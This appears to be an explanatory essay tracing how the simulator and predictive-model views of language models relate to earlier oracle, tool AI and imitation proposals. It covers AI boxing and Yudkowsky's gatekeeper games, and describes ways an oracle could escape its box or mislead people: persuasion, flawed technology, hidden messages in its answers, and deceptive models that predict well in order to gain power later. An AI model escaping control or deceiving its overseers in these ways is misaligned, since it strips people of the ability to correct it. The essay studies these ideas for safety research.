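# How the simulator and predictive-model frameworks of 2022 to 2023 relate to earlier oracle and imitation proposals

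## Which ideas are being compared, and what would show that one came from another?

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An influential view in AI safety research describes them as predictors, systems that estimate what text or observation of the world is likely to come next and that need not have goals of their own. The best-known versions of this view appear in two texts. In *Simulators*, janus (2022) called the models simulators. A few months later, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) called them predictive models and asked how people could use them safely. The field already had two older proposals for safe AI, the oracle and the imitator. These overlap a good deal with the newer ideas, so a reader who knows the early work may take the later texts for a restatement of it.

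### The older proposals and the later texts

An oracle is an AI that its builders restrict to answering questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong contrasted it with the "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference between an oracle and a genie. If someone asks an oracle how to stop global warming, it returns a plan and waits for the next question. If someone tells a genie to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, it sends the letter. Much of the work on oracles concerned the harm that answers alone can do. One variant, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

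In imitation proposals, engineers record what a person does and train a system to do the same in similar circumstances. Machine-learning researchers were calling this "behavioural cloning" by 1995, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano later discussed it as "mimicry". The hope was that a system that did only what a person would do would be about as safe as that person.

The pseudonymous janus wrote *Simulators* while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Its central claim is that a language model resembles a law of physics in that it carries a situation forward step by step. *Simulators* calls the characters and processes in the generated text "simulacra" and distinguishes their goals from the model's.

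Hubinger began the research for *Conditioning Predictive Models* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and continued it at the AI company Anthropic. The paper treats a language model as a predictor of observations and considers which observations to give it so that its predictions are useful and safe. Its basic proposal is to have the model predict the work of capable humans, such as safety researchers.

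The main dates are these:

- 2012: Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom publish a long analysis of how to control and use an oracle.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* devotes a chapter to oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools.
- Mid-2010s: Christiano writes about mimicry as a way to build safe AI.
- By the end of 2017: Armstrong has described the counterfactual oracle.
- 2019: OpenAI releases the language model GPT-2. Hubinger and four co-authors introduce the term "inner alignment".
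- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, the model that janus credits with changing their view of what prediction could lead to.
- 2021: janus describes language models as "multiverse generators". Christiano and colleagues publish *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on how to find out what a predictor internally represents about the world.
- September 2022: janus publishes *Simulators*, about three months before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
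- January to February 2023: Hubinger and colleagues finish and release *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

The oracle and imitation proposals concerned machines that nobody had built, whereas janus and Hubinger could observe working language models. An idea in the later texts could therefore have come from the older literature or from watching the models.

### How a language model is trained and used

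A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. One sentence provides many such exercises. *Simulators* gives the example "The answer is a question", which provides four. After "The", the correct next word is "answer", after "The answer" it is "is", and so on. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, because the text provides both.

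Training scores each prediction by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in a large body of text, the words "The patient asked the" are followed by "doctor" in 60% of cases, "nurse" in 25%, "surgeon" in 10% and some other word in 5%. For simplicity, the other words can count as a single token. The table compares a model whose probabilities match these frequencies with one that gives "doctor" too high a probability.

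| Next token | Share of cases | Accurate model: probability | Loss | Overconfident model: probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| surgeon | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Average | | | 1.03 | | 1.36 |

The overconfident model scores better whenever the word is "doctor", but its worse scores on the other words outweigh that gain. If *q* stands for the true frequencies and *p* for the model's probabilities, the average loss is −Σ *q* ln *p*, which is lowest exactly when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. It rewards accurate probabilities about the text rather than true statements, so where the text repeats a false rumour, the model scores well by predicting the rumour.

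In pretraining the text already exists, so a guess cannot change the token it is scored against. This will matter for self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because someone made them. But the guesses are not wholly separate. As janus notes, later positions in a passage use computations from earlier ones, so training also shapes the earlier computations to help with later tokens.

A program produces text by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the passage and running the model again. In the example, it would draw "nurse" a quarter of the time. If the model then gave "for" a probability of 0.4, the continuation "nurse for" would have a probability of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Two runs from the same starting text can produce very different results, because each draw changes the passage used for the next one. Users can also set the sampling "temperature"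 to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely token.

The starting text, called the prompt, is a condition in the sense of probability theory. The model gives the probability of what follows, given the prompt. A prompt can also change what the model infers about things the text never mentions. Say 70% of the passages with "The patient asked the" describe a daytime clinic, where "nurse" follows in 10% of cases, and 30% describe a hospital ward at night, where it follows in 60%. Overall, "nurse" follows in 25% of cases (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6), the figure in the table. If an earlier sentence makes clear that the scene is a ward at three in the morning, the probability of "nurse" rises to 60%.

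Hubinger and colleagues base their whole approach on this kind of backward inference. They compare the process that collects the training data to a camera. The model predicts what the camera would record, and users can condition it only on recordings, never directly on facts. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued by saying that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming the research group ARC, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The new heading made a document with such a claim more likely but, as the paper points out, the result did not show that the model was making its best attempt at the problem.

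Developers had also fine-tuned that version of GPT-3.5, which means they trained it further after pretraining. Fine-tuning may use chosen examples or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine which outputs the training reinforces. Hubinger and colleagues extend the word "conditioning" to some of these methods, in particular reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model's probabilities. But they are unsure whether a model trained on human feedback is best described as a predictor.

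Low training loss also doesn't determine what the network is doing internally. Hubinger and colleagues list several possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a true predictive model of the world, and a deceptive agent that predicts well in order to gain power later. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. The 2019 definition concerned models that carry out an optimisation of their own. The 2023 paper uses the term more loosely, for the problem of getting a model that really is a predictor, and reserves "outer alignment" for using such a predictor safely. The main claim of *Simulators* also holds only insofar as the model is inner-aligned.

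### What counts as evidence of influence

Historians of ideas have long disagreed about how to tell influence from resemblance. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l'influence en histoire des idées* ("On influence in the history of ideas"), discusses a dispute about the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The German jurist Georg Jellinek compared passages of it with the American state declarations and concluded that these were its essential source. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy answered with parallels from Rousseau. Both men relied on comparing texts, and later research traced the Declaration to many intellectual compromises. Carvalho objects that scholars infer a common cause from a similarity without looking for the causal link. Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa* ("On tracing influences in intellectual history"), goes further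 and argues that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That standard is too strict for texts only a few years old, whose authors left citations, acknowledgements and public comments, but the difficulty of proving influence is a good reason to speak of probabilities.

An explicit citation shows that an author knew of a work by the time of publication, but it shows much less about where the idea came from. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers. The researchers rated 54% of the references as having had minor or very minor influence on their research choices. They had found about 58% before the project began or in its early phase, and the rest later, when many of the main decisions had been made. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation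 count, but only from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000.

A missing citation does not prove that an author was unaware of earlier work, either. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, studied articles in biogeography and found that most of the influence on them went uncited. Both studies concern academic articles, whereas *Simulators* is a forum post. No referee asks a forum author to add references, so a forum post probably contains fewer citations included for show than a journal article does, and probably omits more of the work that influenced it.

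Authors' own accounts of what influenced them come closest to direct evidence. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) defines an influential reference as one that the citing authors call influential, on the ground that nobody is better placed to judge. It also acknowledges that authors can be wrong, either because they didn't notice a work's effect on them or because professional jealousy keeps them from admitting it. Such an account is most useful when it is specific and was written before anyone raised the question of priority.

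Personal contact shows that an idea could have passed between two researchers. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, found that when researchers knew a cited author personally, the odds of a one-step higher influence rating on a five-point scale were about 1.8 times as great. The odds of a higher rating for how well they knew the paper were more than three times as great. These are associations, which could arise because people who work on the same problem tend both to know one another and to use one another's work. An acknowledgement shows that a conversation took place, but rarely what was discussed.

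Timing can rule out influence but cannot establish it, because people often reach the same idea independently. The relevant date is when the idea formed, which may be well before publication if drafts were circulating.

A shared idea is evidence of borrowing to the extent that it is more likely to appear in a text that drew on the earlier work than in one written independently. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a general thought such as "predicting people is safer than building an agent" would appear in 80% of texts that drew on the older literature and 40% of texts that did not. Finding it would only double the odds of borrowing. An arbitrary detail, such as an odd name or a needless step in a procedure, might appear in 50% of the first group and 1% of the second, so finding it would multiply the odds by fifty. Editors of old manuscripts use the same logic when they trace copies through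 shared mistakes. A detail is harder to judge when it looks arbitrary but the problem forces it on anyone who tries to solve it. The counterfactual oracle's erasure event, the random event that hides an answer from people so that the training procedure can score it, may be such a detail.

### Four possible histories for a shared idea

An idea is *borrowed* if the later author took it from the earlier source. The best evidence is a citation where the later text uses the idea, or the author's explicit acknowledgment of the source, together with dates showing that the earlier source was available in time.

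An idea is *absorbed indirectly* if it reached the later author through other texts, conversation or the shared ideas of a research community. The author may not know where it began. The sociologist Robert Merton described an extreme form, "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing and eventually forget its source. Supporting a claim of indirect absorption requires a plausible chain of intermediaries, preferably with names and dates.

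An older idea is *used as a contrast* if the later author knew it and defined a new position against it. The author has not adopted the idea, but it is still an influence because it determines which differences the author thinks are worth stating. *Simulators* uses the idea of an oracle in at least this way. A single text can use one part of an older proposal as a contrast and borrow another, so each verdict has to be about a particular idea rather than a whole text.

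An idea is *rediscovered* if the later author arrived at it without taking it, directly or indirectly, from the earlier source. Merton collected many such cases in science, including some in which the discoveries were made years apart. Rediscovery is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires proof that the later author did not take the idea from the earlier source. The historian Quentin Skinner's standard for claims of influence also requires proving negatives. The later author must have known the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have reached it alone. Hardly any case fully meets the last condition.

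An author who absorbs an idea indirectly may cite no source for it, just like one who rediscovers it. A documented path from the old source to the new author distinguishes absorption from rediscovery, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against absorption in a small field. For instance, Hubinger and his co-author Johannes Treutlein both commented on janus's drafts of *Simulators*, and an idea passed on in such comments might never appear in a reference list.

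## What did the oracle proposals written before 2017 say?

The early authors defined an oracle by what its builders would let it do, and left much of its internal design open. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom analysed the idea at length with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). The paper describes an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong made the case more briefly in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, written at about the same time.

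### Why confine an AI to answering questions?

Armstrong's oracle is confined to a "box", meaning that it has no machinery to move things and exchanges only text messages with people. The box removes the many physical ways to escape that a system with access to a factory could find. If the box is well designed, the oracle can escape only by getting people to open it.

Armstrong also argued that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have most of their own values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. An oracle therefore doesn't need a full description of any group's values, which would be very long. Armstrong used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description, as a rough guide to difficulty. By that measure,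 a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build, though Armstrong did not ask readers to take the estimate literally.

Even when an oracle's rules leave out human values, they are still hard to specify. A rule that the oracle must stay in the box needs a definition of the oracle that covers its copies and near-copies. It also needs a definition of "staying in" that lets waste heat leave the box but forbids the system from building a laser and firing it at the outside world. And if the system worked out a new physics in which electrons don't exist, rules written in terms of electrons might no longer constrain it.

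### How could answers alone do harm?

Armstrong worried most about persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had tested this in text conversations where he played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who could keep the AI in or let it out. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. Five games are weak evidence about how real gatekeepers would behave, but they show that a person of ordinary human intelligence can sometimes succeed.

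An advanced oracle would presumably do better. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares it to "a committee of extremely smart and convincing people" working together at high speed. Such an oracle could work out each gatekeeper's weaknesses and offer a world without poverty or disease in exchange for its freedom. It could provide useful technology with hidden flaws. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

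Armstrong's physical precautions included a sealed metal cage in a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. Armstrong preferred simple barriers to sophisticated ones because an oracle might hack an advanced lock, but without limbs it could not break down a wall.

Other precautions restricted information. If the oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. A probability given to three significant figures carries about 10 bits, so an oracle limited to the three words would need roughly six times as many answers to pass the same hidden message. The limit slows manipulation but doesn't prevent it, because a truthful-looking "yes" can still push people towards a particular decision. Operators could also reset the oracle after every run, which would disrupt some of its long-term plans. Armstrong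 expected less from restricting what the oracle learns, because a very intelligent system could deduce a lot from the questions it is asked.

Other precautions were meant to catch an oracle that was already misbehaving. People could limit their questions to ones they could eventually solve themselves, then check a random sample of the answers. They would have to choose the sample after the oracle had answered, so that it could not tell which answers they would check. If a thousand sampled answers all proved correct, the operators could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the answers were wrong. That is reassuring about routine errors, but much less so about a single well-chosen lie. Armstrong also suggested putting the same question to several different oracles that could not communicate, so that they could deceive people only if they all arrived at the same lie.

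Armstrong called the analysis "a generally discouraging exercise" but still recommended steering advanced AI research towards oracles. He argued that the box made many other precautions possible, and that even imperfect precautions could be combined.

### Karnofsky's tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this discussion began with the wrong kind of machine. His 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute included an argument that a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can take the route, change the settings or ignore it. The program does not act to maximise anything in the world, so tricking the user would serve no purpose.

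Karnofsky held that a tool and an agent differ in a single step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate calculation from execution. Karnofsky believed that they could do so in nearly all existing software and, with less confidence, that they would be able to in general AI.

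Karnofsky answered three of the objections that critics had raised. Some expected any powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites itself and so becomes an agent. Karnofsky replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others pointed out that a tool might need to gather data, which is a kind of action. In Karnofsky's design, the tool takes its existing data as fixed, though it might have a few safe, preset ways to collect more. It could recommend any further collection to its users, who could give it more freedom to gather data as tests showed that this worked. Others thought that people would build agents anyway to gain power. Karnofsky replied that such people would be unlikely to pause for the institute's safety theory either.

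*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) had described the design in more detail a year earlier. In this discussion of the institute's work, Karnofsky wrote out a short program for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the action whose outcome scores highest. Prediction is only one component of the program, which also chooses an action but does not carry it out.

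Yudkowsky therefore called the proposal a "planning Oracle" and argued that it hid most of the difficulty. No program can go through every possible action, so its recommendations depend on how it searches as well as on the scoring rule. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much harder than scoring a list of routes.

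The display step was also a problem. A driver can check a route on a map, but a biologist may not be able to check that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. If designers therefore reward the system for making people understand its plans, it must predict how people will react to different explanations and choose among them accordingly. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a forum commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. It has predicted that this answer will lead the patient to suicide, which would remove the disease at no cost and make the answer accurate.

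In an early comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the full version of Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky allowed that there might be some difference in safety between tools and agents. He objected that calling a system a tool or an oracle does little to make the underlying mathematics safe.

The disagreement between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky depends on whether any part of the system selects answers for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's short program doesn't, because it scores the action it recommends and produces the report afterwards. Yudkowsky's objection applies once designers also optimise the report, which they would be tempted to do whenever the answer was too complicated for people to check. Karnofsky's distinction is therefore more reassuring for answers that are easy to check, as with Google Maps, than for the superhuman advice that would make such a system most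 valuable.

### Bostrom's four types

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares the tool with three other kinds of AI, which it calls "castes". The table shows how each kind of system might help a city that is running short of water.

| Type | What it does | In the city with too little water |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | An official asks how to secure the supply. The oracle returns a plan for a reservoir and waits for the next question. |
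| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | An official orders a reservoir. The genie buys materials, directs the building work and stops when it is finished. |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, often towards long-term goals | The sovereign has the general goal of keeping the city supplied. It decides for itself when to build, repair or ration. |
| Tool | Performs a function without having been designed to pursue goals | An engineer enters figures for rainfall and demand. The program displays several designs with their costs, and the engineer chooses. |

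Bostrom considered the difference between a genie and a sovereign small, mainly a matter of how broad their instructions are. A genie could describe what it was about to do, which would give people a chance to stop it. But if people had to keep a genie under heavy physical restraint, they might do better to ask an oracle for blueprints instead.

In principle, each type could do the work of the others. A city could ask the oracle what a sovereign would do and then follow the advice. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, noted in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that the types therefore differ more in how people would control them than in what they could ultimately achieve. The oracle is not clearly the safest type. It could give its operator enormous power, and a reader's notes on the chapter, *From Superinelligence*, list only limited protection against an operator who uses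 it foolishly. Even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful, though, for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number.

From the outside, the oracle and the tool in the table do nearly the same thing, since both produce a plan and leave the decision to people. Bostrom doubted that the tool's lack of designed-in goals would make it safe if it had to search for solutions to hard problems. In the reading group's discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, one participant took Bostrom's argument to be that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. Another replied that one can pause an ordinary constraint solver and see exactly what it will do next, so agents could emerge unnoticed only in opaque systems such as neural networks. A later comment cited the 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors on inner alignment, which considers how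 training can produce a model with goals of its own.

Janus later criticised the four types as a poor fit for language models. How far that criticism applies depends on what the early authors thought was inside an oracle.

### Agent, predictor or both?

Oracle proposals written before 2017 usually described an agent with goals, confined so that it could act only by answering questions. But they did not define an oracle as having goals, and Bostrom explicitly allowed for one without them.

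Armstrong declined to assume a particular design because nobody knew how an oracle would be built. But his discussion of safety attributes motives to the oracle. A boxed oracle is dangerous because it would try to get out "if it wanted to", and the most promising precautions shape what it wants. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* says, "we seek to find the OAI motivations that will result in this happening", where "OAI" is the oracle and "this" is staying in the box and answering truthfully.

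Designers might supply the motivation by writing rules, by specifying a utility function (a numerical measure of what the system should maximise), or by training with human feedback. Armstrong thought that feedback could convey ideas too complex to write down, but would also teach the oracle to manipulate people, because it would learn which answers are rewarded and build a detailed model of the humans rewarding them. Pretraining does not teach a language model to do this, since nobody's reaction affects its score. One proposed utility function would make the oracle indifferent to the effects of its answers on people, which the counterfactual oracle was later also meant to achieve.

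Karnofsky read the joint 2012 paper as describing an "agent trapped in a box". He also knew of a version carefully designed to want to answer helpfully, which he considered about as hard to build as an AI with fully human-friendly goals. One reader of his critique objected that only the helpful version should be called an "oracle". Karnofsky treated the tool as something different because both versions have a utility function.

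Bostrom's definition was wider. According to *Superintelligence 15*, the chapter says that an oracle could be either a "non-agentlike 'tool'" or a rational agent "constrained to only act through answering questions". Grace therefore classed oracles as a kind of tool or, if they are constrained agents, a kind of genie. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, classes them only as a kind of genie and adds that people often assume oracles are boxed. Armstrong's undated slides, *AI safety*, list the "boxed oracle", "tool AI" and "goalless oracle" as separate proposals, which suggests that "oracle" alone did not imply a lack of goals.

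Yudkowsky doubted that a goalless oracle was possible. In an earlier post quoted by Grace, he wrote that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". He argued that to find a good answer among countless bad ones, a system must decide what to learn and which lines of reasoning to follow. Karnofsky found this argument too vague, since existing software also searches for good answers without anyone needing to suppose that it wants anything.

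Systems that only predict are hard to find in the main texts, but commenters on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* discussed them. One described an oracle as having an implicit drive to issue correct predictions, and warned that it might therefore choose predictions that would come true because people heard them. Another replied that this would happen only if the system compared possible answers by their consequences, and that an engineer who already had a good predictor could use its best estimate instead. A third was less sure, because a general predictor might treat its own output as one more fact about the world to be predicted. These commenters were discussing whether a predictor has to behave like an agent at least six years before GPT-2, though none proposed building a predictor by training it on ordinary text.

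## What did the imitation proposals written before 2017 say?

Imitation proposals depend on prediction, because the system has to work out what a person would do in its position. Paul Christiano developed several versions between 2014 and 2016 on a blog about controlling AI, and Arbital hosts copies of the posts. In 2016, largely because of Christiano's influence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made "robust human imitation" one of eight topics in a new research agenda.

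### Copying what a person does

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls the simplest version a "copycat". Such a system needs a clear definition of what it means for a person to be in its position. Christiano suggested imagining that the person operates the machine by remote control. Training would then go roughly like this:

1. The person does a task through the machine, using commands in the same format as the machine's own outputs.
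2. Engineers record each command along with the machine's sensor readings at that moment.
3. A learning algorithm uses these records to predict the command from the readings.
4. In use, the machine predicts the person's command and carries it out.

The person may know things that the sensors miss. The algorithm then has to make the best prediction it can from the readings alone.

Christiano responded to the objection that predicting a person seems a roundabout way to solve the problems that the person is solving. He said the predictor could use ordinary AI techniques as tools, such as a planning algorithm to help predict which plan a person would follow. This makes the proposal more practical, but it puts planning back inside the predictor.

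The main attraction of imitation was safety. A system that pursues a goal searches for any strategy that will achieve it, including ones its designers never thought of. A perfect imitator, in Christiano's words, "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in the same position. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the new agenda, described imitation as giving up some of the benefits of advanced machine learning in exchange for milder failures.

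### Learning what a person would approve of

Approval-based training instead has the system predict how a person would rate its possible actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines a person called Hugh who oversees an AI. For each possible action, the AI estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

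An imitator can only do things Hugh would do himself, while an approval-directed system can also take actions he would never have thought of, as long as he would recognise them as good. But a search for highly rated actions can also turn up ones that Hugh rates highly by mistake.

Hugh's judgment also limits the system's performance. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by having Hugh judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. The system might make billions of these decisions a second, but Hugh would not actually have to rate them, because the system would predict his ratings. The predictions could also assume that Hugh had assistants, powerful computers and more time than he could spare in practice. Christiano preferred a few hours to a very long time, because someone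 who thought for long enough might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that it was a simulation.

*Approval directed agents* considers several ways to obtain the predicted ratings. In the easiest case, engineers already have a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. They ask it what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to rate the action. In a harder case, they have only a learning algorithm and a set of actions that Hugh has rated. Christiano thought this version promising but would not have used it when the stakes were high.

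The rating scale affects which action the system chooses. Suppose the system assigns a bridge a 1% chance of collapsing, but predicts that Hugh will know for certain whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the system crosses. Hugh can prevent this by making ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. To use invented figures, he could rate a needless detour 0.995, a necessary detour or a safe crossing 1, and a collapse 0. The detour then has an expected rating of about 0.995, slightly above the crossing's 0.99.

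Christiano argued that errors in this kind of training would do less harm than errors in a goal. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the system would behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. Armstrong had warned that training an oracle on human feedback would teach it to manipulate the people who give the feedback. Christiano's design was meant to remove the incentive to manipulate by having the system choose each action for the rating Hugh is predicted to give that action, not for any effect on how he gives ratings.

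Christiano thought approval suited a weak reasoner that is unlikely to fool Hugh, and imitation suited a powerful one that can copy him successfully. Real systems would probably be strong in some respects and weak in others, so a system might be able to manipulate Hugh but not imitate him.

### How could imitation exceed one person's ability?

An AI that copies a person can do no more than that person, and many tasks are too hard for anyone. For example, robots already performed movements that people could not manage by remote control. *Against mimicry* proposes imitating a person who has help from an AI. The person might use one AI for basic motions while demonstrating a complex task, and a second AI would learn to copy the combined performance.

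HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which Christiano described in January 2016, repeats this step without end. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* defines it as a person with a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would. The imitated person also has such a machine, so each copy can consult further copies.

Suppose Hugh has fifteen minutes to find out whether a conference for 200 people would be cheaper in Lisbon or Vienna. That is too little time to work out both budgets, so he asks the machine for the total cost in each city. To answer the question about Lisbon, the machine does what Hugh would do with fifteen minutes and a machine of his own. This imitated Hugh asks three smaller questions, about rooms, the hall and travel. The copy that receives the question about rooms needs no help. It multiplies 200 people by three nights at €100 and answers €60,000. With invented prices,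 the full set of answers might look like this:

| Question | Lisbon | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| What will the rooms cost? | €60,000 | €78,000 |
| What will the hall cost? | €20,000 | €15,000 |
| What will travel cost? | €40,000 | €35,000 |
| What will the conference cost in total? | €120,000 | €128,000 |

Hugh compares the two totals and chooses Lisbon. The answer required nine pieces of work, of which Hugh did one and the machine imitated eight. A harder question could require thousands. But mistakes accumulate. If each of the nine pieces had an independent 1% chance of containing an error, about 9% of such answers would contain at least one.

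Nobody can build an endless series of perfect copies, so Christiano also defined versions that use a particular prediction algorithm. Engineers could first train the algorithm to predict Hugh working alone, then to predict Hugh with the first predictor as an assistant, and so on. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Humans consulting HCH* points out that every level needs its own training process, so the full version would need infinitely many.

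These systems cannot be more capable than the algorithm behind them. Christiano did not know whether they would even match it, and had particular doubts about the version based purely on prediction. He was more hopeful about a version that uses reinforcement learning to produce answers that a person, helped by the same kind of system, would rate highly. A more cautious person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve that person's interests.

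An alternative was to look for the actions that the ideal HCH would rate highest. Christiano expected this to produce better actions, but nobody could supply those ratings as training feedback.

### What if the imitator is weaker than the person?

HCH addressed the limits of the person being imitated. Christiano considered the limits of the machine more fundamental, because even a system that is superhuman in many ways may be unable to match people in others. His example in *Against mimicry* is a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

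Ideally, the robot would stack the blocks slowly, but a robot that always fails ranks higher on several natural measures of closeness. The table gives results for three of these measures, assuming the robot's failures are identical to the person's.

| | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 5% | 0% |
| Accuracy of an ideal judge shown one trial, equally likely to be from either | 97.5% | 100% |
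| KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's | 3.0 | Infinite |
| Share of trials in which the robot stacks the blocks | 0% | 100% |

The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is infinite for the slow robot because the person never stacks slowly. The log loss used to train language models would not solve the problem, because it does not reward a slow success either. Language models have less of this problem, since they can output any text that a person can type, but their weakness is in working out which text the person would have written.

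The example also undermines the safety argument, because only a perfect copy is guaranteed to do nothing its user wouldn't do. With an imperfect copy, the outcome depends on how the system approximates behaviour it cannot fully reproduce, and in this example people would not even want it to do only what its user would do. Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot had reproduced the intended behaviour. But he still wanted to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own dangers. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from the most promising 1% of possible actions, was another attempt to avoid maximising too hard.

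*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a September 2015 post on Arbital, describes Christiano's fix, which is for the person to deliberately act in a way the machine can copy. The idea builds on generative adversarial networks, a method in which one neural network produces examples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. In each round, Hugh and the imitator both attempt a task, and an evaluator (a second AI system) guesses which attempt came from whom. The imitator tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for the imitator as far as he can while still completing the task. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt.

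This method can teach only abilities in the "intersection" of what Hugh and the machine can do. If Hugh can move only by walking and the machine only by crawling, the intersection contains no way to move. In general, training fails on a task when the evaluator can divide the successful methods into a "human" group, none of which the machine can learn, and a "machine" group, none of which Hugh can learn. Christiano thought the machine probably could not do any such task in a human-like way.

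The training rewards the machines only for success at the guessing game, not for their effects on the world, and Hugh's own decisions supply all the planning towards the task. The evaluator adds some protection. Hugh would almost never do something catastrophic, so an evaluator that could recognise a catastrophe would detect an imitator that caused one. Engineers could also block any action that the evaluator rated as probably the machine's.

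Hugh can adjust his behaviour only if he understands what the evaluator is looking for. He might learn this from detailed feedback, from the evaluator's explanations, or by inspecting a transparent model. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* adds that a sufficiently good evaluator could settle on its model before Hugh acts, so he would have one fixed model to study. The evaluator and imitator also have to be about equally strong, as experiments with adversarial networks had already shown.

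All this would take a lot of human work, so Christiano wanted people to step in only occasionally once the system was in use. On those occasions, the system would pause before acting, Hugh would produce his own action without seeing the machine's, and the evaluator would guess which was which. The imitator would choose every action as if it were going to be checked this way, an idea Christiano called counterfactual oversight.

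### MIRI's search for a reliable imitation

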